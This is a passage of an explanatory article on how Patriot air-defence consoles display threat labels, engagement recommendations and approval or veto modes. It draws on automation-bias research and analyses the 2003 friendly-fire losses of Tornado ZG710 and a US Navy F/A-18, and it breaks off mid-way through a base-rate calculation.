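# How the display of automated threat classifications and engagement recommendations affects operators' decisions

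## Labels, recommendations and default responses on an operator's console

Air-defence systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar, work out which are dangerous, and fire interceptor missiles at those that threaten the places they protect. Computers do most of the sorting, and operators at consoles usually have authority to order or stop a launch. The operators rarely see the object itself. They see a symbol on a screen with a number, a word such as "hostile", and sometimes a place in a list or a recommendation to fire. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have long examined how the form of such messages affects what people do and whether they notice when the machine is wrong. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their computers had reported missiles where there were none.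 Airline pilots face a similar problem with resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb or descend from a collision-avoidance computer.

Patriot is a useful example because the U.S. Army published the system's console procedures in some detail. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for crews, breaks an engagement into nine events, from the search for targets to the assessment of the kill. The software has changed since then, but any such console still has to take a radar return through much the same steps. COTS Journal's *Patriot™ air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface* reports a claim by Raytheon, the manufacturer, that a newer interface with 3-D graphics speeds up soldiers' reactions and reduces the potential for errors.

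### From radar return to launch

Suppose a Patriot radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying towards an airfield that the battery defends. Once the software can follow the return steadily, it opens a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and identity. A symbol for this track, which we will call track 417, appears on the screen. Anything the radar did not look for has no symbol, and the map may not show that part of the sky went unsearched. If a battery narrows its search, the sector lines on the screen at battalion, one level up, do not change. The battalion receives a separate alert, but an empty patch on its map can mean either clear or unsearched sky.

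Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid reply in the most secure mode automatically labels the track a "true friend". Other outcomes are harder to show well. When a battalion operator orders a battery to send the question, the screen shows "IFF INCOMPLETE" if four seconds pass without a completed exchange, and a different alert if the reply is garbled. A simpler screen could show all of these outcomes as "no friendly reply", but the operator couldn't then distinguish an aircraft that stayed silent from a question that never got through. Silence itself proves little, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too.

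*FM 44-100-2*, another Army manual, lists target classification and target identification as separate functions of the Patriot radar. A classification label gives the kind of object: aircraft, anti-radiation missile (ARM, a missile that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself), or tactical ballistic missile (TBM, a short-range missile that falls on its target along a ballistic path). An identity label gives its side. In the 1987 software the identities were true friend, friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile, and the computer assigned most of them by adding up points. It compared the track's location, speed, IFF reply and jamming signals with criteria that the crew had entered beforehand. Friendly signs added points, hostile signs subtracted them, and the computer repeated the sum every few seconds. Crews could choose among three sets of point values,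 for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path could get different labels depending on the set in use. The label "hostile" doesn't show the total, its distance from the threshold, the signs that produced it or the set of values in force. A designer could put any of these on the screen, but operators would then have more to read.

The label also affects which tracks the computer can engage automatically. Under the default setting, "weapons tight", the computer could engage hostile tracks but not unknown ones. When track 417 changes from unknown to hostile, the operator sees a new label and the track becomes eligible for automatic engagement.

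Ranking follows. The military term for this step and the choice of weapon is threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA): computing which tracks are most dangerous and which weapon should engage each. Patriot's central quantity was the time left to fire:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If track 417 is 70 seconds from the airfield and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to meet it, the crew has 45 seconds to launch. A negative value means that the target could arrive before a missile could reach it. The computer placed eligible tracks in a "to-be-engaged queue", sorted first by the importance of the place under threat and then by interceptor flight time. It moved tracks with less than ten seconds left ahead of others in the same category. The computer recalculated the queue every second, but the battery's screen kept the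 old order until the operator pressed a button. A blinking target number showed that the order was out of date. The rank also doesn't show whether track 417 is first by a small or a large margin.

The last steps are the proposal to engage and the launch. In semiautomatic mode, the operator pressed a switch for each target, and the U.S. Army instructed operators to engage targets mainly in queue order. In automatic mode, the computer fired without a switch press, after a review period that the crew could set from 0 to 30 seconds. In both modes, the same column of the display showed a release time that counted down to zero. Zero meant that the operator could now fire with a good chance of a hit in semiautomatic mode, but in automatic mode it meant that a missile was about to launch. A dash in front of the number meant that only the review period was delaying the launch.

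Just before launch, the computer sent another IFF interrogation, and a valid secure reply cancelled the engagement. A person or another part of the software could also intervene, and the screen does not necessarily show which one did. In the military symbol standard *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, the letters HF beside a track mean "hold fire" whether the operator or the machine imposed the hold.

### One track, four formats

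Designers of an operator's console can present the same evidence about track 417 in very different ways. The messages below are invented, but each has a counterpart in real systems.

| Format | What the screen shows | Kind of display | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 417 HOSTILE | Status | No launch |
| Ranked list | 417 at the top of five tracks, 45 seconds left | Status, with an implied order of action | No launch |
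| Proposed action | ENGAGE 417? | Command, approval mode | No launch |
| Countdown | ENGAGING 417 IN 12 SECONDS, with a stop button | Command, veto mode | Launch after 12 seconds |

A status display shows the machine's estimate of the situation, while a command display shows an action to take. The ranked list falls between them. It contains no order to fire, but once an army trains its operators to shoot from the top down, it works as an engagement recommendation, which is a proposal by the machine to fire at a track or to fire a particular weapon at it.

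The right-hand column gives the default response, which is what the system does if the operator does nothing. In approval mode, which researchers also call management by consent, the system acts only after the operator agrees. In veto mode, or management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or still checking the IFF reply, the system will leave track 417 alone in approval mode, which spares a friendly aircraft but may let an attacker through. In veto mode, it will launch a missile. Approval mode also leaves a record of the operator's button press, whereas a record from veto mode can't show whether an operator who did nothing agreed or wasn't paying attention.

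Any of the four formats can include a confidence cue, which is any sign on the display of how likely the machine's label or advice is to be right. It might be a percentage after the word "hostile", a broken outline around the symbol, or a note that the IFF exchange is incomplete. The 1987 Patriot console had a similar cue about the shot rather than the target's identity. A letter M beside a target meant that hills might hide it from the radar before the interceptor arrived. The computer did not delay an automatic launch because of the M, and the Army advised operators to use their own judgement and wait. The cue therefore helped only crews that had time to read it and knew that it would not delay an automatic launch.

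### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used scheme for sorting these formats. It divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and a machine can take over each stage to a different degree. For track 417, the radar's search is the first stage. Adding up points and attaching the word "hostile" is the second, so classification and identity labels belong there. "ENGAGE 417?" is a choice of action, the third stage, and the launch sequence is the fourth.

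A label is easier to check than a recommendation. An operator who sees a label can compare it with the track's speed, height and IFF history before deciding what to do. If the console shows only a recommendation, the operator has to work out which label it rests on and then find the evidence for that label, while the time to last launch runs down. A recommendation based on a mistake at the analysis stage looks no different from one based on sound evidence.

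Approval and veto are adjacent levels of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank's older ten-step scale runs from no help at all to a machine that ignores the human. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes human work rather than just replacing part of it, and can bring new demands for coordination. For example, the Army wanted automatic identification to free Patriot operators to handle unusual tracks and monitor the machine's decisions, which is a different job from identifying aircraft.

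Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that stage models like this one may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions can conflict with observations in real settings. This is a good reason not to treat the stages as a theory of the operator's mind, but they are still useful for describing what a given message contains.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking the other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as firing at track 417 on the console's recommendation when the track's IFF history indicates that it is friendly. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it.

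In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this and related studies, aided students on average missed 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce (41%) and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events (3%).

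Students in a laboratory differ greatly from a missile crew, but trained pilots did not do obviously better than the students. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a related simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then stated on a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

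The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in computers does not explain their errors. Students who believed that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the user's attitude and steers organisations towards more training or stricter procedures, which do not address all the causes. These remedies do not change the layout of the screen, for example.

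### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

Acceptance rate alone is a poor way to compare two display formats, because it doesn't show whether operators accepted the right recommendations. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations to fire, of which 90 are right. One crew accepts the 90 right ones and refuses the 10 wrong ones. A second crew accepts nine out of ten without checking them, and so accepts 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Both crews have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the first has made no mistakes, while the second has fired at nine aircraft it should have left alone and let nine real threats pass.

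In general, if *r* is the share of advice that is right, *H* the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

acceptance rate = *r* × *H* + (1 − *r*) × *F*

The more accurate the aid, the less the total reveals about *F*. If an aid is right 99% of the time, the totals for a crew that accepts every error and a crew that catches every error can differ by only one percentage point. Appropriate reliance means a high *H* and a low *F*, so a good format increases acceptance of right advice and reduces acceptance of wrong advice. A format that increases both makes the aid more persuasive, which may still be useful if the aid is nearly always right.

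In the flight experiment, the benefit of the aid depended on how often it failed. The abstract reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which was true on the 12 events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because on the 88 events that the aid handled properly they averaged 83.03 against 71.85. At those rates, their advantage would vanish if the aid failed on about one event in five, assuming that they did not grow warier, which they probably would. This comparison also counts every event equally, but firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to stop an incoming missile are not equal, and a crew may weigh them differently on different nights.

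Raising *H* while lowering *F* requires information that distinguishes good advice from bad. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every directive shown to half of the students. This made no significant difference to the number of wrong directives they followed, which averaged 3.25 of six across the whole study. The word appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it didn't help the students tell them apart.

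## The anti-radiation missile label and the loss of Tornado ZG710 in 2003

At 2348 GMT on 22 March 2003 (0248 the next morning in Kuwait), a Patriot missile destroyed Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados, and its crew had checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot had just begun to descend towards the base when the missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 metres), killing both crew members.

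The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When their radar tracked the Tornado, a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew then launched a missile in self-defence, and the Board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement in force. The crew decided to launch, so automatic mode, which matters to the loss of the F/A-18, does not explain the loss of the Tornado.

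American investigators also cleared the crew of negligence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder. The British Board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors.

The Board and an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, both say the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The article also says three minutes passed between the classification of ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile and its destruction, which presumably includes the IFF query and the interceptor's flight. Even so, three minutes is hard to reconcile with the Board's account, in which the track met the criteria for that classification as the aircraft began to descend and the interceptor hit just after the descent began. The article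 cites no source for the three-minute figure.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory of human factors work on the system, gives a third figure of less than ten seconds. Hawley mentions it in passing, in a sentence about engagements of ballistic missiles, and doesn't say when the ten seconds start. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so one minute is the best supported of the three figures. Patriot control stations also carried a data recorder, according to *FM 44-100-2*, so a more exact record may exist, but the Ministry's summary has no timeline.

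### How the computer reached the label

Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles in the battery's computer covered the many types available around the world. The Board considered these criteria far too broad and thought the Army should have based them on the known threat from Iraq.

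The Ministry of Defence did not publish the actual values, but an invented example shows how broad criteria can match an aircraft. Suppose that one type of missile flies at 250 to 400 metres per second in a dive of 5 to 15 degrees, and another flies at 700 to 1,000 metres per second in a dive of 30 to 60 degrees. A computer that has to recognise both and checks speed and angle separately will accept anything that flies at 250 to 1,000 metres per second and dives at 5 to 60 degrees. This includes combinations that neither missile flies, such as a slow, steep dive, and each extra type on the list can widen the ranges further. A fast jet descending to an airfield could easily fall inside them. If the enemy has only the second type, the crew can remove the first from the list, and the jet would no longer match because it is too slow and its dive is too shallow.

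There is a case for broad criteria, because a battery that fails to recognise an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and the people near it, and intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong. But broad criteria also produce more false labels. The number of false labels depends on how many friendly aircraft fly past, and in this war coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

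According to The Cove, the IFF on the other Tornado in the pair was working. That aircraft presumably flew home by a similar route and descended in a similar way, and no Patriot battery shot it down. If its flight profile also met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, only its IFF reply distinguished it from ZG710, and the category would in practice have included almost anything that descended towards the battery without replying to IFF.

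*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, argues that the crew could have narrowed the criteria without new software, by typing them into the console's tables, if battalion headquarters had told them what to enter. The Board's published findings do not discuss this. If McCarthy is right, the category was broad partly because of the settings chosen, and the operators saw the same symbol whatever the settings were.

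### What the crew could see

The Ministry of Defence reported what the symbol meant but not what it looked like or what other data the crew could call up. The best public guide to the console is the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, which predates the software used in Iraq. According to the manual, two operators sat at separate consoles in a van. One started and monitored engagements, and the other was responsible for keeping the battery from engaging friendly aircraft. When an operator selected, or "hooked," a track, the screen showed where an interceptor launched at that moment would meet it. The engagement queue and its countdown were on another display.

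Symbols on the map showed how far an engagement had gone. A broken hexagon marked a track in the queue, and it became solid when the battery launched. The console then drew a missile symbol moving away from the battery, with a line to its target. If a track threatened the battery itself, the crew received a self-defence alert, as long as they had entered the battery in the list of places to defend. These symbols and alerts showed urgency and progress, but the Army's account of the engagement sequence describes no measure of how well a track fitted the category the computer had given it.

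The designers did let operators see raw evidence for one narrower question, whether a track was a jammer sending back false copies of the radar's pulses. When the computer could not distinguish these copies from an ordinary echo, it prompted the operator to look at two traces of the returned signal and enter 0 for an ordinary track, 1 for a jammer of this kind, or 2 if he couldn't tell. Answering took time and attention that a crew under attack might not have, and the Army advised crews to switch the prompt off if it came up so often that it interfered with their other work.

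In the 1990s, Army researchers studied a similar display on a prototype console for THAAD, a missile defence system that the Army was developing to operate alongside Patriot. In *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996) showed soldiers and design engineers a paper version of the engagement queue with ten items of information, and gave them 20 seconds to pick the three they would consult first and the three they could best do without. In a scenario about unexpected enemy capabilities, at least 60% of the soldiers put the type of missile among their first three. This suggests that soldiers look at the type label early when the threat is unfamiliar. The ten items did not include the system's confidence in that type, so the study did not test whether the soldiers would have wanted it.

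The documents therefore show that the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and that the Army's 1987 description of an engagement includes no confidence cue for such a label. They don't show what the 2003 screen lacked, and the Board did not include the display among its eight factors. Later commentators go further. According to The Cove, the officer who authorised the engagement had no access to other information and relied solely on the system's recommendation. McCarthy reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found shortfalls in Patriot's displays, but he does not say what they were. Neither writer describes the track data on the screen that night, so we can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that the console gave the crew no sign that the label might be wrong.

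A confidence cue might not have helped. The Ministry of Defence stated that the track had met all the classification criteria, so a score calculated from them could well have been high, even though the criteria also fitted things other than missiles. The crew would have needed a different kind of message, such as "ARM, also fits aircraft without IFF", or a comparison of the track's speed with the speeds of the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Researchers have tested several ways of showing how reliable an identification is, but a score that is wrong for the same reason as the label makes the label more convincing.

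### From a doubtful match to a right to fire

The computer's label determined which rules applied. According to The Cove, the battery was operating under "weapons tight", so if the computer had labelled ZG710 an unknown aircraft, the crew would have had no authority to fire at it without further evidence. Once the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile flying at the battery, the crew could fire in self-defence. The same rules applied whether a track barely met the missile criteria or matched them perfectly. The Board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to prevent crews from engaging a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile.

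The label also made the lack of an IFF reply less suspicious, because missiles don't carry transponders. An operator who thought the track was an aircraft would have had to allow for a broken transponder. The crew's own IFF check was less independent than it looked, because Patriot already used the lack of a reply to help identify missiles. A single transponder failure could therefore have let the wrong label pass every check, including the final IFF check before launch.

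This makes it hard to say whether the crew showed automation bias. They made a commission error, but the term automation bias fits only if they neglected other evidence. They had little of it, just the IFF result and perhaps the track's speed, height and heading. The term fits if those figures were on the screen and looked unlike a missile's, but less well if they were ambiguous or the crew could not get at them in time. Hawley applies the term to Patriot operators in the war, but his analysis was meant to explain how the Army got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, and he says it is not a step-by-step dissection of what the operators did.

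### One minute, and what more time would have changed

The Board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The symbol was an estimate from one part of the descent, but a plain symbol looks the same whether it appeared three seconds ago or has been steady for a minute. A designer could display the label's age or mark tracks whose label has recently changed, although the Board did not suggest either.

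Whether waiting was reasonable depends on how much time the crew had. As an invented example, suppose a track is 40 kilometres from the battery and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. An anti-radiation missile at 800 metres per second would arrive in 50 seconds, leaving 20 seconds to decide. A jet at 250 metres per second would take 160 seconds, leaving 130. A slower track therefore gives a crew more reason to doubt the label and more time to check it. The 1987 console showed the time left to fire, so operators with the right training could have used it as a reason to wait.

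The Board found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This makes some sense, because a crew that fires early may have time for a second shot if the first misses, and a crew that waits too long when the missile is real could lose its radar. The operators also had no way of knowing that the label was likely to change soon. Even the Board, which knew how the descent would have continued, said only that reclassification was probable. The Ministry of Defence did not publish how long the crew would have had to wait, so it is unclear whether the label would have changed within the minute they had.

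### The display against the Board's other factors

A change in any of several other factors could have prevented the shooting without a change to the display. The clearest example is the transponder, since the Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It found no firm evidence that ZG710 had sent any IFF reply during the mission, and thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault.

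The Tornado's crew also had a display problem. Some power failures in the IFF system did not trigger a cockpit warning, so a failed transponder looked the same to them as a working one. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but nobody could follow them without knowing about the failure. The RAF commander who reviewed the Board's findings recommended modifying the system so that every failure mode triggered the warning, and having a control authority check IFF after every take-off.

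All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery's equipment. The Board concluded that this increased the probability of the accident, and McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a second check that the battery should have had. Under the 1987 software, a valid Mode 1 reply just before launch would have put the engagement on hold. The missing codes therefore put aircraft with a Mode 4 fault at risk, but they may have made no difference to ZG710, because a power failure that disabled its entire transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

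The battery's isolation probably mattered more. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. In a connected Patriot unit, according to a 1987 U.S. Army description, the battalion's computer compares each battery's tracks with those from other batteries, adjacent battalions and the brigade, then sends back any identity it already holds. This crew had to judge the track almost entirely from their own radar. The Board thought a wider picture would probably have led them to identify ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. According to McCarthy, the relay was too slow for a voice call to settle the question in time.

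Of the factors the Board identified, the battery's isolation is the most closely connected with the display. A conflicting identification from a second source would have been a better confidence cue than a score based on the same criteria as the label, because it would not have depended on those criteria. In the 1987 software, the battalion received an alert when units reported conflicting identities that the computer could not resolve. A battery without a data link could not benefit from this, so its crew would see the same symbol whether or not anyone else had reason to doubt it.

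Training affected how the crew would have read any display. The Board found that their instruction had focused on generic threats, with too little on the threats specific to Iraq or on how to spot false alarms. Hawley adds that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Army did not change its training or procedures to reflect this, and crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Crews who believed this had no reason to look for track data that might contradict a symbol. McCarthy recommends that crews learn to judge a track's flight characteristics for themselves and decide whether to override the computer, which they can do only if the console shows those characteristics quickly enough.

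Hawley's history also suggests that a better screen would solve only part of the problem. Early human factors assessments of Patriot concentrated on controls, display features and symbols, and Hawley says that he and the other assessors missed the larger problem. As the Army added automation, operators went from running the system by hand to supervising a machine, and neither their training nor the assessments kept up. After the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the deficiencies seen in Iraq. Friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent in the test. The crews had not met their training objectives beforehand, so these results could have been due to poor training, remaining software faults, or both.

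## The false ballistic missile track, automatic mode and the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003

On 2 April 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado ZG710, Patriot missiles destroyed a second friendly jet, a US Navy F/A-18. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying it back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when two missiles hit it near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed him. The crew that shot down the Tornado had decided to launch, but this time the consoles showed an incoming ballistic missile, the battery was in automatic mode, and the officer whose order led to the launch apparently thought he was only getting the launchers ready.

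### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement. Hawley (2017) adds in *Patriot Wars* that an operator can still abort an interceptor in flight in either mode.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot before the Army fielded it, traces its two modes to different origins. Semi-automatic mode was a small step from Hawk, an earlier Army air-defence missile. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the designers had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an officer gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran the battle mostly without human input. Hawley thinks this was reasonable in a nuclear war, when people would accept very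 high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and the radar evidence is more ambiguous. He calls its engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual cases. The Army's guidance when it first fielded Patriot in 1984 was that crews should not use automatic mode.

The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because of ballistic missiles, which must be engaged in a process too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came home confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that wrong classifications had nearly led crews to shoot down friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against heavy reliance on automatic mode, and says it had no effect. This is his own account, but he also reports that a technical specialist on the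 Army's 2003 investigation told him the paper had predicted what happened.

His main criticism is that automatic mode is almost all or nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence how the computer handles an engagement without taking over. For example, a crew with a two-position switch cannot set the computer to prepare every ballistic missile engagement but wait for approval whenever a friendly aircraft is within 20 kilometres of the track.

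### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders improvised by having batteries put their launchers on standby. This left the computer in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each track before they let the system engage it.

The standby arrangement was sensible because it changed the default response from launch to no launch, while the computer could still do the fast calculations that a ballistic missile engagement needs. Its weakness was that an order about launchers released the missiles, and the order did not have to mention a target, whereas an operator in semi-automatic mode approves a particular target. An officer who wanted to save time by preparing the launchers while he checked a track had to give the same order as one who wanted to fire.

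The arrangement may also have left operators too little time to veto the launch. If the review period before an automatic launch ran while the launchers were on standby, it could already have ended for a track by the time they returned to ready, and the launch would follow almost at once. The published accounts of the F/A-18 shooting do not mention a review period, but they describe a launch that came too quickly for anyone to check the track.

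### From the first report to the launch

The most detailed description of the screens is in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11 News. Riggs had travelled with the Patriot battalion involved, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, but left before the shooting, and he relies on unnamed sources for that night.

Riggs and his crew saw several false missile tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told the journalists that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a Patriot battery in Jordan had already had problems with false tracks, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the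 false tracks for practice, so the soldiers had to work out for themselves how to recognise them.

On 2 April, one battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which accepted the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported this sequence from US Central Command's summary of its investigation. According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

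Riggs's sources say the screens of the second battery, Echo Battery, showed a ballistic missile symbol unlike any of the false tracks crews had seen before. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. If this is right, the display included a kind of confidence cue, which made a false label more believable.

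Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that he meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. If automatic mode applied only to ballistic missiles, as its name implies, the order would not have led to an automatic launch had the same track been labelled as an aircraft.

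The interceptors were two PAC-3s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile, destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. According to Hawley, the seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, told the magazine that the homing device must have been faulty too, because an interceptor should search only a limited area and these had made significant course corrections to reach the jets.

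The screens then showed that the ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated. The computer was still using the wrong label that had led to the engagement. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

A second F/A-18 was flying with White's and survived. On the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles (160 kilometres) south of Echo, its symbol changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but had more time than Echo and waited to examine the flight data. The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. The crew had authority to fire but held back because they did not trust the system.

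This makes automation bias an incomplete explanation. Hawley's 2007 review attributes both shootings partly to unwarranted trust in automation, but soldiers in this battalion knew about false tracks and were trying to tell them apart from real ones. They seem to have believed this label because it had more corroboration than the others and left them less time. Riggs's sources may have wanted to present the crews sympathetically, so their description of the screens deserves some caution.

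### Where the official account differs

The accounts differ on what the command post ordered. According to The Washington Post, it ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, who published ten months before Central Command released its summary, and Hawley, whose team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, both describe an order to get the launchers ready. Their version is more likely, because the newspaper was paraphrasing a short summary and could easily have turned an order that resulted in a launch into an order to launch. Hawley is the only source for the claim about what the tactical director intended.

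There is also little physical evidence to settle such points. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of its classified report on Patriot, says investigators of the war's friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the launch but did not. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board's recommendation and her statement can both be true, since a recommendation need not lead to punishment and Central Command's head had the findings reviewed before their release. NBC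 News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details, whereas investigators had found that the Tornado's shooters followed their procedures.

More importantly, the two accounts differ about the track itself. In Central Command's account, the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. In Hawley's, there was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and the F/A-18 happened to be near it. *Machine Failing*, a scholarly article on software and military accidents, describes how the pulses of Patriot radars could produce false ballistic missile trajectories when the radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Postol proposed a similar mechanism, in which the computers matched false targets with real aircraft nearby.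 Both accounts could then be partly right, because the F/A-18 may have caused the track without flying the path that the computer calculated.

Whether a better display could have exposed the error depends on what the radar was tracking. Riggs reports that operators could press a tab for "track amplification data", which showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the missiles had left before anyone at Echo could check. If the radar was following the F/A-18, the speed would probably have exposed the error. If the track was a phantom, its calculated speed might have looked like a missile's, and the check would have reassured the crew. Alpha's experience with the other F/A-18 favours the first possibility, although the delay alone may have saved that aircraft.

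### What the displays told the tactical director about the mode

Hawley offers two explanations for the order. Either the tactical director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, or he forgot under pressure what returning the launchers to ready would do. Human factors researchers call this a mode error, an action that would be right in one state of the machine but has a different effect in another.

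None of the published accounts describes whether or how the command post's screens showed each battery's mode, so it is unclear whether the tactical director overlooked an indication of the mode or never had one. The 1987 battery console gives little reason to think the mode was clearly displayed, since its countdown appeared in the same column in both modes.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If he did not know the mode, he might have learned it from a permanent indicator beside each battery's symbol. If he knew and forgot, an indicator that had looked the same for days might not have reminded him, and he would have needed a message stating what the order would do. The battery operator who returned the launchers to ready could have asked the tactical director whether he meant to fire after seeing a message such as "READY WILL LAUNCH 2 MISSILES AT TRACK 417" (invented wording).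 Against a real missile, asking would have used up some of the few seconds left.

A designer could also have separated the two actions, so that launchers could become ready without releasing any missile until someone approved a target. The tactical director's order would then have been safe whether or not he remembered the mode. The change would also have added a step for a crew under heavy missile attack, when automatic mode is most useful.

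### How many missile labels were false

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war and judged eight successful and the ninth probably so. It also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in that period, roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights per missile, even a classifier that seems very accurate can produce many false labels.

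Suppose that the computer labels 99% of real ballistic missiles correctly, and that it mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile. These rates are invented for illustration, and Patriot's real ones are not in the Board's summary. The expected numbers of labels are

real missiles labelled as missiles = 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9

friendly sorties labelled as missiles = 41,000 × 0.0001 = 4.1

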